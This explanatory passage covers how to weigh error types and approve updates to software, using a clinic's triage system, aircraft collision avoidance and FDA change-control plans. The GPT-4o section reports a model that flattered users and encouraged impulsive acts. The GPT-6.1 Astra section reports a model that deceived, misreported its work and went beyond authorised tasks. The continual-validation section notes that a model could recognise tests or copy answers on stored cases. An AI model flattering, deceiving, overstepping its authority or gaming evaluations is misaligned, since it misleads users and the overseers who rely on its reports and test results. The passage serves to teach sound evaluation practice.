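Other costs can be added in the same unit. Suppose the new system's licence costs an extra ten hours of nurses' pay per 10,000 messages, or 200 units. One-time training takes 60 hours, or 1,200 units, which the clinic spreads over the next 100,000 messages at 120 per 10,000. The new system's clearer reasons save the nurses five hours of reading, or 100 units. The new system then costs an extra 220 units, which lowers the break-even cost from 56 to 45. The calculations below leave these items out.

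### Where more evidence would help

The clinic can recalculate the break-even cost with other plausible figures to see which uncertainty matters most. The first four rows of the table use the test results and the ends of their 95% intervals. The last two rows count only the missed messages that nurses don't catch and assume that nurses catch none of the invented symptoms.

| Assumption | Break-even cost of an invented symptom |
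| --- | --- |
| Test results as they stand | 56 |
| 92 fewer false alarms instead of 120 | 55 |
| 31 invented symptoms instead of 20 | 36 |
| 4 fewer missed urgent messages instead of 20 | 16 |
| Nurses unprepared: 30 uncaught misses with the old system, 32 with the new | 1 |
| Nurses fully adapted: 30 uncaught misses with the old system, 20 with the new | 31 |

The last two rows are the better guide, because the weight of 50 is for a miss that nobody catches. With unprepared nurses, the old system's weighted errors total 30 × 50 + 300 = 1,800, and the new system's total 32 × 50 + 180 = 1,780, plus the invented symptoms. The new system is then worth having only if an invented symptom is no worse than a single false alarm.

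More evidence is useful where a plausible result would change the decision. If the clinic's doctor thinks an invented symptom is about as bad as ten false alarms, the old system comes out ahead only in the row for unprepared nurses. Testing another 10,000 messages would narrow the intervals but probably wouldn't change her mind, while a rehearsal that measures how many misses the nurses catch could. If she thinks an invented symptom is as bad as 40 false alarms, the number of invented symptoms matters too. False alarms don't need more study, since the uncertainty about them moves the break-even point by only about one false alarm.

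### Where severity weights come from

The clinic can base its weights on what happened to patients. It could follow up the 60 urgent messages that the old system missed and record who needed hospital treatment as a result. Such data are better than opinion, but serious outcomes are rare. If two of the 60 patients came to serious harm, the true share could be from below 1% to about 12%. The clinic also can't learn the outcomes of invented symptoms from the old system, so it has the least data on the error type whose weight is most in doubt.

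Expert judgement can supply the missing weights. Most doctors can't say offhand how many false alarms are as bad as one missed message, but they can choose between concrete alternatives. An interviewer can ask a doctor whether she would rather have the software miss a particular message or raise 20 false alarms, then change the number until she finds the choice hard. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, suggest inferring weights in a similar way from the preferences of regulators, manufacturers and pilots' associations. But experts know more about some harms than others, and a doctor may underestimate how much false alarms disrupt a nurse's day.

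Evaluators can also ask the people who bear the harm how bad each error is, or observe their choices. Economists estimate the value of reducing a risk of death partly from the extra pay that workers accept for dangerous jobs. Governments use such values to compare safety projects with other spending. Goodall cites US Department of Transportation figures of $9.4 million for preventing a death and $13.30 for saving one person an hour of travel. At those values, preventing one death is worth about 700,000 hours of saved travel time. Many people would find that exchange distasteful, but a planner who chooses between a safer road and a faster one still trades lives against time, even without writing down a rate.

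### When people disagree about the weights

The clinic can calculate the result across the whole range of people's weights to see whether their disagreement changes the decision. Averaging the weights would hide that disagreement. If nurses give an invented symptom a weight of 5, doctors 30 and a patients' representative 80, only the representative would reject the new system on the test results.

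People may also disagree about the weight of a missed urgent message, *m*, measured in false alarms. On the test results, the break-even weight of an invented symptom is (20m + 120) ÷ 20, or m + 6, so the choice depends on whether an invented symptom is worse than a missed urgent message by more than six false alarms. But if the nurses are unprepared, two more misses go uncaught with the new system, and the break-even weight becomes (120 − 2m) ÷ 20, or 6 − m ÷ 10. A higher *m* then favours the old system, and if *m* is above 60, the old system is better even if invented symptoms do no harm. The clinic should measure the catch rate before it debates the value of *m*.

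Medical researchers have a standard way to show how such a choice depends on the weights. In decision curve analysis, which Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in 2006, they compare tests by their net benefit. For the clinic, the formula is:

net benefit = urgent messages caught ÷ all messages − (false alarms ÷ all messages) × p ÷ (1 − p)

Here *p* is the threshold probability. When a message has this chance of being urgent, a doctor would be equally content to have a nurse open it at once or leave it in the ordinary queue. A doctor who chooses 2% accepts 49 false alarms for each urgent message caught, because 98 ÷ 2 is 49. Choosing *p* therefore also sets the weight, and many doctors find *p* easier to choose. The clinic's weight of 50 corresponds to a threshold just under 2%.

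The table gives the net benefit per 10,000 messages for three weights. It also includes the option of treating every message as urgent, which catches all 500 urgent messages but raises 9,500 false alarms.

| Weight of a missed urgent message | Old system | New system | Every message treated as urgent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 410 | 442 | −450 |
| 50 | 434 | 456 | 310 |
| 500 | 439 | 460 | 481 |

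A value of 456 is equivalent to catching 456 urgent messages with no false alarms. The new system beats the old one at every weight, so the clinic doesn't need to settle the dispute to compare them on these two error types. But someone who gives a missed message a weight above about 233 should prefer to have nurses open every message immediately. People who name very high weights often haven't noticed this implication. The formula assumes that the 9,500th false alarm is no worse than the first, which is unrealistic for a clinic with a dozen nurses.

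Net benefit doesn't include invented symptoms, so the clinic has to subtract them separately. If each invented symptom has a weight of 10 and each missed message a weight of 50, the 20 invented symptoms are as bad as four missed messages, and the new system's net benefit falls from 456 to 452.

### Replacing an aircraft collision-avoidance system

Aviation regulators have had to make this kind of comparison for software that can both prevent and cause collisions. Large airliners carry TCAS II, a system that detects nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb or descend if a collision seems likely within about a minute. It follows a large set of hand-written rules. Katz and colleagues report that it reduces the risk of a mid-air collision about 62-fold if both aircraft carry it and both crews obey. But as air traffic grew, it raised more unnecessary alerts, and engineers found it hard to predict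 the effects of changing any one rule.

Its intended successor, ACAS X, has severity weights built in. The designers assigned a large penalty to a collision and smaller penalties to giving an alert, strengthening it or reversing it. A computer worked out in advance which instruction has the lowest expected penalty in each situation and stored the results in a table. The system can therefore stay silent when no manoeuvre would prevent an imminent collision, because an alert would only add to the total penalty.

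The designers spent 15 months alternating between running simulations and adjusting the weights. They began with weights for only near-collisions and a few kinds of alert, but needed considerably more before the system behaved acceptably, according to *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* (Stroeve, 2023). The clinic should likewise expect its first list of weights to produce some verdicts that its doctors reject, and should resolve those on practice cases before the comparison begins.

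Regulators hardly needed to weigh the main totals, near-collisions and alerts, against each other, because ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X meant to replace TCAS II, reduced both in simulations. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) reports that it lowered the probability of a near-collision by between 17% and 54%, depending on the set of encounters, and halved the number of alerts. A near-collision means that two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. RTCA, a US standards organisation, accepted ACAS X as the next standard in September 2018.

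A total of near-collisions, however, combines those that the system failed to prevent with those that it caused by sending an aircraft the wrong way. Engineers have long counted the two separately. Drumm (1996) describes how Lincoln Laboratory compared versions of TCAS by simulating each encounter as it would have unfolded without the system. Stroeve did the same for TCAS II and a development version of ACAS Xa, assuming that pilots always obeyed the system. The table gives near-collisions per million encounters. The "not prevented" columns count those that would also have happened without either system, and the "caused" columns count those that would not have.

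| Flight paths | Not prevented, TCAS II | Not prevented, ACAS Xa | Caused, TCAS II | Caused, ACAS Xa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| With turns | 2,080 | 47 | 168 | 10 |
| With changes in climb or descent | 1,800 | 1,600 | 85 | 122 |
| With both | 3,930 | 3,430 | 338 | 485 |

In the first two rows, ACAS Xa is at least as good on both counts. When aircraft change their rate of climb or descent, it prevents more near-collisions but also causes more. In the third row, it prevents 200 more per million encounters that would have been near-collisions, and causes 37 more per million that would have ended safely. If both kinds of error count equally, it therefore does better only if the safe encounters are less than about 5.4 times as common as the others. When aircraft also turn, the limit is about 3.4. If causing a near-collision counts as twice as bad as failing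 to prevent one, both limits halve.

Stroeve built these encounters to cover different kinds of flight path, not to match real traffic, and draws no final conclusion about which system is better. EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) comes closer to an answer. EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic, simulated encounters modelled on radar data and equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours. The software could prevent a near-collision in some of these encounters and cause one in others. ACAS Xa was 16% to 24% safer than TCAS II when pilots followed its instructions and about 47% safer when one pilot did not. It also gave about 60% fewer instructions.

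ACAS Xa was still less effective than TCAS II between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft carried a collision-avoidance system. Stroeve placed all his encounters at 12,000 feet, which may partly explain his less favourable results. ACAS Xa also gave instructions in only 85% of very close encounters, compared with 97% for TCAS II, though EUROCONTROL found no harm to safety from this. EUROCONTROL recommended accepting ACAS Xa. It judged that the loss between 5,000 and 13,500 feet was about a tenth of the overall benefit, and that better performance with pilots who disobeyed instructions made up for it. It also asked for pilots' training material to mention that some very close encounters would no longer trigger an instruction.

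### The case against a single sum

A sum doesn't record who is harmed. Goodall describes another patent, in which a self-driving car in the middle lane has a large truck on one side and a small car on the other. It can reduce the total danger by moving towards the small car, since a crash with the truck would be worse. Over millions of miles, drivers of small cars would have slightly more crashes and truck drivers slightly fewer, though nobody asked any of them. The clinic's total could hide a similar shift:

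| Patients | Urgent messages | Missed by old system | Missed by new system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing in a second language | 50 | 6 | 11 |
| All others | 450 | 54 | 29 |
| Total | 500 | 60 | 40 |

A defender of cost-benefit analysis would reply that keeping the old system also harms the other patients, whose messages it misses. Almost any change makes someone worse off, but over many changes most people will gain. The clinic can also give extra weight to a disadvantaged group. If an invented symptom is given a weight of 10, each miss among second-language patients would have to count about 4.7 times as much as a miss among the others for the old system to be the better choice.

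Gains and losses don't even out if the same people lose each time. Goodall gives the example of self-driving cars that keep farther away from vehicles likely to do more damage in a crash. These cars could then crash more often with small, cheap cars, whose owners tend to be poorer. The clinic may be able to avoid the conflict by keeping the old system for messages written in a second language, if it can recognise them reliably. Together, the two systems would then miss 35 urgent messages, fewer than either would alone.

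Some people also hold that certain errors are unacceptable at any rate, and might refuse any software that could mark "I have taken an overdose" as routine. The cost-benefit reply is that no software or nurse can be guaranteed never to do this, and that the old system may do it more often. Strict priorities can also lead to bad choices. Goodall considers a car whose rules put avoiding other vehicles above everything except avoiding pedestrians and cyclists. It might speed up for a 1% chance of escaping a collision instead of braking and having a mild one.

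That reply is convincing for rare errors nobody can predict, but less so for a fault testers have found. Goodall points out that the government's $9.4 million figure applies to reducing small risks spread over many people, and doesn't entitle anyone to pay that sum and kill someone. He suggests that a life should count for more as death becomes more certain. If testers discover that the new system marks every message containing a particular phrase as routine, the next patient who uses that phrase in an emergency will almost certainly be missed. The clinic should have the vendor fix the fault before release, however good the total looks.

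A third view is that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. Goodall recalls the runaway tram puzzle, in which many people would divert the tram from five people towards one, but would not push a man in front of it to save the five. This view can rule out software changes that bring large improvements. The new system corrects 45 missed messages and 165 false alarms, which prevents 2,415 units of harm. It introduces 25 missed messages, 45 false alarms and 20 invented symptoms, which cause 1,495 units of harm if an invented symptom counts as 10. If the clinic weights each unit of harm caused more than about 1.6 times as heavily as each unit prevented, it must keep the old system.

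The cost-benefit reply is that patients are equally ill whether or not the clinic caused the harm. Giving caused harm extra weight also makes the verdict depend on which system came first. If the clinic counted caused harm double, it would keep whichever of the two systems it already had. One reason to keep the old system is that nurses have adapted to its errors, but the clinic already accounts for this by counting only uncaught misses.

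The distinction makes more sense if the clinic compares each error with having no software. A missed urgent message would have waited in the ordinary queue without the software, so the software has failed to help. An invented symptom leaves the patient worse off than having no software, just as a wrong instruction that causes a near-collision is worse than no instruction. This comparison gives the same answer whichever system came first. If the clinic doubles the weight of invented symptoms for this reason, from 10 to 20, the new system is still better when nurses have fully adapted, because the break-even weight is then 31.

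### Adding vetoes and limits to the rule

The clinic can keep the sum and restrict what it may decide:

1. List the few faults that rule out a release until someone fixes them, such as a known phrase that hides emergencies. A doctor checks individual cases for these.
2. Set a limit on harm to each group that the clinic has reason to worry about, and compare the limit with the unfavourable end of the group's interval.
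3. If the new system passes, choose the system with the lower expected cost.
4. Apply the same vetoes and limits to the old system. If both fail, use whichever does less harm, restrict what it handles, and set a date for replacing it.

European planners used a similar structure for ACAS Xa. They called some criteria "showstoppers", which the system had to meet whatever its other merits. A failure on a lower-priority criterion was acceptable if improvements elsewhere made up for it. EUROCONTROL treated the criteria as guidance, because the planners had written them for the system's development. Its own rule for accepting the system was that performance must not worsen on average, or worsen seriously in any area it observed.

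International standards also set separate limits for different situations. According to *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022), a system equivalent to TCAS may leave at most 18% of the original near-collision risk when the other aircraft has no such system, and at most 4% when it has one. A manufacturer therefore can't make up for poor protection against unequipped aircraft with excellent protection against equipped ones.

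ACAS X also does not use a simple sum when several aircraft threaten at once. For each possible manoeuvre, it finds the worst expected result against any one of them, then chooses the manoeuvre whose worst result is least bad. A clinic that followed this principle would compare the worst-off group under each system. It would choose the old system, which misses 12% of urgent messages in both language groups, because the new one misses 22% of those from second-language patients. This protects the worst-off group but ignores how many other patients benefit, so a limit for each group is usually the better compromise.

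Every veto gives something up, and the person who proposes one should state what. Based on the test results, a clinic that rejected the new system solely because it invents symptoms would in effect be treating each invented symptom as worse than 56 false alarms.

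## Releasing the new system in stages and approving later updates

The clinic found that the new system makes fewer errors overall than the old one, but it missed more emergencies and more urgent messages from patients writing in a second language. Nurses who aren't prepared for its misses would catch few of them.

### Replace, hold or replace in part

The clinic can keep the old system, replace it outright, or run both and mark a message urgent whenever either system does. The paired counts show how each choice would have worked on the test messages:

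| Choice | Missed urgent messages | Emergencies among them | False alarms | Invented symptoms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the old system | 60 | 4 | 300 | 0 |
| Replace it outright | 40 | 12 | 180 | 20 |
| Use both | 15 | 1 | 345 | 20 |

If a missed message counts as much as 50 false alarms and an invented symptom as much as 10, the errors total 3,300 for the old system, 2,380 for the new one, and 1,295 for the two used together. Using both instead of the new system alone is therefore equivalent to avoiding up to 1,085 false alarms, or saving about 54 hours of a nurse's time, per 10,000 messages. The benefit is smaller if nurses catch some of the misses.

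Running both systems raises 45 more false alarms than the old system alone, which exceeds the clinic's margin of 30, so whoever approves the exception should record the reason. The clinic thought of this combination after seeing the results, so it should test the combination on new messages. If it can't run both systems, it should keep the old one until the vendor has dealt with the missed emergencies.

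### Running the new system unseen

In a shadow run, the new system processes every real message, but nurses see only the old system's output. No patient depends on the new system yet, so the clinic can do a shadow run even while holding back the release.

A shadow run reveals crashes and delays, and it shows whether the test messages resembled real ones. The two systems marked 2.8% of the test messages differently, so if they differ on 6% of real messages, patients are writing things that the test left out. If the clinic receives 2,000 messages a week, a 2.8% rate would give a doctor about 56 disagreements to read. She should read them the same day they arise, because some will be urgent messages waiting in the routine queue.

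Balachandran designed his method of labelling only disagreements for shadow runs. When he tested it on models he had deliberately made worse, it flagged them after a median of 964 cases. A shadow run can't show how nurses will respond to the new system's reasons, because the nurses never see those reasons.

### Releasing it to a small share of users

The next stage shows how people use the new system. The clinic could choose a tenth of its patients at random and send their messages to two nurses who work only with the new system. If every nurse saw a mixture, none would learn the new system's errors, and the clinic couldn't measure how many of those errors nurses catch.

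A clinic that tries the new system on a small share of its messages will learn little about rare errors. A tenth of the clinic's messages is 200 a week. About ten of those are urgent, and the new system would miss fewer than one of the ten. A vendor serving 200 such clinics would collect 40,000 messages in the same week, so the vendor should look for rare errors across all its customers while the clinic watches how its own nurses cope.

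### Sending each kind of case to the better system

The clinic could send messages from second-language patients to the old system and all others to the new one. On the test messages, this would have resulted in 35 misses. This costs less than running both systems on every message, but the result depends on how well the clinic recognises second-language messages. If it recognised only 80% of them and sent 5% of the others to the old system by mistake, there would be about 37 misses.

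The evidence for this split is still weak. The new system missed 11 urgent messages from second-language patients and the old one missed six. Even if those 11 include all six that the old system missed, the systems differ on only five messages. If the two were equally good, one of them would miss all five 6% of the time by chance. The clinic should confirm the difference on new messages before it builds anything. It should also sort messages by something it already knows, such as the language in the patient's record, since Sheng and Lu had little success with general signs of risk.

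### Keeping the old system ready

A return is useful only if it is quick. Waymo took until November to correct the school-bus fault in its August release. An organisation that can go back to an earlier version doesn't have to leave a fault in service while engineers look for the cause. The clinic needs:

- a working copy of the old system, with a licence that lasts through the trial
- a named person on each shift who may switch back without asking anyone
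- a record of which version handled each message, so that staff can run recent messages through the old system after a return
- a rehearsal of the switch, including the message viewer and other connected software

The clinic should keep the old system available until the new one has handled enough messages to reveal the rarest error the clinic worries about. By the 3 ÷ *p* rule, an error that affects one message in 10,000 takes about 30,000 messages to find, or 15 weeks at the clinic's full volume. Switching back to the old system doesn't undo harm already done to patients, so the clinic still needs the earlier stages.

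### Setting a stopping threshold for each error type

A stopping threshold is the number of errors at which the clinic switches the new system off. The clinic should set one for each error type before the release, because people who have worked on a release for months can easily find reasons to continue.

Suppose the small release lasts for 2,000 messages. The old system still runs on all of them, so a doctor learns at once when it catches an urgent message that the new one missed. The test results give the expected number of each error, and the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of rare events, gives the chance of reaching a threshold:

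| Error | Expected | Stop at | Chance of stopping if the rate is as expected | Chance of stopping if the rate is three times as high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Urgent message that only the old system caught | 5 | 11 | 1.4% | 88% |
| False alarm from the new system | 36 | 51 | 1% | Over 99% |
| Invented symptom | 4 | 10 | 0.8% | 76% |
| Unlisted error that could seriously harm a patient | 0.1 | 1 | 10% | 26% |

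The doctor guessed the expected number in the last row. The clinic stops at a single error of this kind because one could be a disaster. It accepts a 10% chance of stopping a system that is no worse than expected, because the old system is ready and a false stop causes only a delay. Together, the four thresholds would stop such a system about 12% of the time.

Staff can check the counts every day without raising these percentages. A count never falls, so if it reaches the threshold on any day, the final count would reach it too. But staff must look for every error type, which includes comparing the new system's reasons with the messages. Checking 200 reasons a week at 15 seconds each takes 50 minutes.

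### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

A small release can also mislead, as OpenAI found in April 2025 when it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

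The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main training signal that had limited flattery.

The model did well on OpenAI's stored test sets, including most of those for behaviour, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. But some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Flattery was not on their list of things to check, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery for some time and had researchers working on related problems, but it had no test for flattery before release. Managers gave the good test results more weight than the testers' vague unease and released the model.

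The A/B test was unlikely to expose the model's flattery, because it measured whether users liked the model, and people often like being flattered. A larger trial would only have made OpenAI more confident in the result. The clinic would make the same mistake if it checked for invented symptoms by asking nurses whether they found the new system's reasons helpful.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day, so all its users had the faulty model before OpenAI understood the problem. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

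Afterwards, OpenAI said that behaviour such as deception, making things up or an unsuitable personality could block a release, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B results were good. It added tests for flattery, planned an optional early trial for some updates, and promised to announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the flattery clearly went against the company's own published rules, which have a section on it. OpenAI had therefore published the right standard without creating a test for it.

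### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex. The company said on 28 September that the model had not met its safety and alignment standards. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, did not accurately disclose what it had done in some tests, and tended to go beyond the work that users had authorised without checking with them.

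Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less prone to "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task becomes hard (NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*). This improvement may be related to the new misconduct, since a model that tries harder to finish a task has more opportunities to exceed its permission. OpenAI did not let the improvement make up for it. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and telling users what it had done.

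OpenAI gave no new release date for GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*. It plans to train the underlying model further for later versions of GPT-6, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. None of these reports mentions a change to GPT-6 Astra, launched a few weeks earlier, so that model presumably stayed in service.

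The decision suggests that OpenAI will now block a release because of a model's behaviour, as it promised in 2025. But the reports give no test scores or thresholds, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short. The test results may not have been the only reason for the decision. OpenAI was also under pressure over earlier incidents with its AI agents, and Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop it from releasing new models without outside checks.

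### How small losses add up

Small losses can add up across updates even when each approval is careful. Suppose a system is 95% accurate, and each update passes if it is no more than half a percentage point less accurate than the version before. Ten updates that each lose half a point would all pass, leaving the system at 90%. This gradual decline is called *bio-creep*, a term from drug trials, where each new drug may be slightly worse than the one it is tested against.

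Bio-creep, the gradual loss of accuracy over successive approved updates, can happen without anyone cheating. A vendor may make each update a little cheaper to run and slightly less accurate. The clinic's margin allows each update 30 more false alarms than the version before it, so ten updates could raise the new system's count from 180 to 480, far more than the old system's 300. Software is more exposed to bio-creep than drugs are because a company can update it quickly and often.

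### Approval rules in simulation

In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated a manufacturer that keeps proposing updates to a diagnostic program. They measured sensitivity, the share of sick patients the program detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. An update was acceptable if neither measure fell by more than five percentage points and at least one rose.

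One study compared several approval rules. The simplest approve every update, approve none, or test each one against only the latest version or only the first. Two stricter rules test each update against every version approved so far and limit the total risk of bad approvals by making the tests share an error budget. One restores the budget only as old tests pass out of a fixed time window. The other also adds to the budget whenever a version proves clearly better than the last benchmark.

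The table shows average sensitivity over 50 runs. In the first scenario, each proposal made one measure 2.5 points worse and the other 1.25 points better, alternating which measure got worse. In the second, the proposals improved at first and then alternately declined and recovered. In the third, the manufacturer retrained the program on a growing body of data. The first two columns give the final value, and the last gives the average over the whole period, which rewards quick approval.

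| Rule | Slow decline | Rise, then ups and downs | Steady learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approve nothing | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Approve everything | No better than guessing | 71.1% | 92.2% |
| Test against the latest version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| Test against the first version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
| Test against every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |
| Same, with a budget that grows after clear gains | 77.7% | 79.9% | 82.5% |

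Testing against only the latest version allowed bio-creep, and sensitivity fell by about seven points after roughly nine updates. Testing against only the first version prevented this, but in the second scenario it allowed updates that reversed earlier gains, because an update much worse than the current version could beat the weak original. The strict rules avoided both problems, but in the third scenario they approved improvements more slowly, so patients waited longer for a better program.

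All these rules assume the patients stay much the same. When Feng and colleagues varied which of two versions was better over time, the first strict rule ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for the original program. The average gap over the whole period was smaller, 68.7% against 71.2%, but the rule still did harm. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) addresses changing data. Feng and colleagues add that their strict rules can't control errors indefinitely without greatly slowing the approval of good updates. One solution they suggest is a full review by experts every couple of years, with an automatic rule in between.

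### A fixed reference and fresh test cases

An organisation can limit bio-creep by comparing every update with the same fixed reference version. If each update must be no more than half a point worse than that version, ten updates can lose at most half a point in total, rather than the five points they could lose if each were compared only with the one before it. When an update proves clearly better than the reference, the organisation should make it the new reference so that later updates don't lose the gain. It should never do this with a version that merely passed as "no worse".

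The clinic can compare an update with the reference on new messages only if it can still run the reference. If the vendor has withdrawn it, the clinic has only the reference's stored answers to old messages, so it has to reuse those messages to test each update.

Reusing one test set is dangerous because developers learn what passes. In an extreme case described by Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026) in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, a program could copy a sound method's answer on every stored test case but give a false positive on every other case where the correct answer is no. It would pass the test every time. Developers who keep the changes that raise the score will gradually fit the system to the test, even if they don't intend to.

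The clinic should therefore draw new messages for each update and have a doctor label them. It can give the used messages to the vendor, who needs to see the failures to fix them, but it shouldn't reuse those messages to approve an update.

### Continual validation

Sun, Zeng and Wang, statisticians at Purdue University, published a stricter method in October 2026, which they call continual validation. They designed it for AI systems that analyse data and reach a yes-or-no conclusion, such as whether a generic drug delivers its active substance to the body as the original does. The error they control is a false positive, such as declaring two drugs equivalent when they are not. The method has five steps:

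1. Freeze the proposed version, including its language model, instructions and tools.
2. Simulate new data sets in which the correct answer is no. Cover different scenarios, such as small studies and studies that many volunteers leave early.
3. Run the proposed version and a fixed reference method on the same data.
4. Calculate an upper limit on the version's false positive rate in each scenario.
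5. Deploy the version only if every limit is at or below 4.52%. Otherwise, keep the current one.

The chance of ever deploying a version whose true false-positive rate exceeds 4.52% in a tested scenario is then at most 0.5%, no matter how many updates developers propose or how they choose them. Including that risk, the false-positive rate for each future decision is at most 5%.

The guarantee can hold for an unlimited series of updates because each one gets a smaller share of the permitted risk. A share of 0.1% covers possible mistakes about the reference method. The first update gets 0.24%, the second 0.06% and the tenth 0.0024%, and the updates' shares never add up to more than 0.4%. Later updates need stronger evidence, but the required number of simulated data sets grows slowly.

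Sun and colleagues tested the method on a system that judges whether drugs are equivalent and another that decides whether a company should launch a new feature in its shopping app. The language model Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposed ten updates in each of 20 runs. The table shows how many runs deployed at least one version with a false positive rate above 5%.

| Rule for deploying an update | Drug equivalence | Feature launches |
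| --- | --- | --- |
| Deploy everything | 100% | 60% |
| Deploy if it detects more true effects | 100% | 95% |
| Deploy if it passes a stored test | 20% | 0% |
| Continual validation | 0% | 0% |

The rule that required an improvement did the most damage. In the worst case, it deployed a version that launched useless features 81.7% of the time. A system that approves nearly every feature also approves nearly every good one, so it scores well on a test that counts only true discoveries. Continual validation blocked such versions while keeping 82% of the best achievable power to detect true effects in the drug example and 96% in the other.

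The guarantee has several conditions:

- The simulated data must match what the system will meet in use. Of 690 further drug scenarios that the approval tests had not covered, deployed versions stayed at or below 5% in at least 666, and the worst reached 5.8%.
- The version must stay frozen in use. It can't learn from one study to the next, and a supplier can't replace its language model, unless the approval tests covered every analysis the system is allowed to run.
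- The system must not be able to tell simulated studies from real ones. Since OpenAI's GPT-5.2 recognised nearly all conventional tests, this can't be taken for granted.
- Each study gets one binding run, because rerunning the system until it says yes would raise the false positive rate.

The evidence comes from the method's inventors. The guarantee covers only one type of error, so the clinic would need separate limits for missed urgent messages, false alarms and invented symptoms. Realistic patient messages would also be much harder to simulate than drug measurements, so the clinic would probably have to use new, real messages, each labeled by a doctor.

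### The FDA's predetermined change control plans

A medical device manufacturer can agree on future updates with the FDA in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*, which the FDA reviews along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application for each. The FDA's current guidance on these plans for AI is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (final version, August 2025). Its recommendations are not legally binding.

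A plan has three parts:

1. **Description of modifications:** the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make.
2. **Modification protocol:** how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce each change. In its December 2024 text, the FDA divided this into data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures.
3. **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of the changes, and how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

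The 2024 text also asks manufacturers to link each planned change to the part of the protocol that covers it.

A change outside the plan falls under the ordinary rules and may need a new application. The guidance includes a flowchart for deciding this (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). A separate FDA draft covers plans for medical devices in general. According to The FDA Group, a consultancy, changes that don't belong in a plan include fixes for safety problems or recalls, new groups of patients, and most changes that may need new clinical data.

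If the clinic's software were a medical device, a plan to retrain the old system on more messages would not cover a new system that writes its own reasons. Those reasons introduce a new type of error, which the plan's tests would not have measured. A plan also doesn't prevent bio-creep by itself. If its protocol compares each update with the latest version, the device could get worse over successive updates even if the manufacturer follows the protocol exactly. To prevent this, the protocol would have to compare each update with a fixed reference, using fresh test data.

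China's regulator, by contrast, normally requires a new review when the algorithm changes, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*. Retraining on new data requires one only if performance differs significantly from the last registered version. Comparing updates with that fixed version limits bio-creep, but a manufacturer that runs a small test could find no significant difference even after a serious decline.

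Language models fit poorly into plans written in advance. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, with comments due by 19 October. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) explains that such devices can change through their underlying model, their instructions or their safeguards. The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The discussion paper sets no policy, but it raises the possibility that manufacturers will have to monitor the underlying model as well as their own product, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The clinic's vendor can't plan for a change that its model supplier makes without notice, so their contract should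 require notice and enough time to test the new model before the supplier withdraws the old one.
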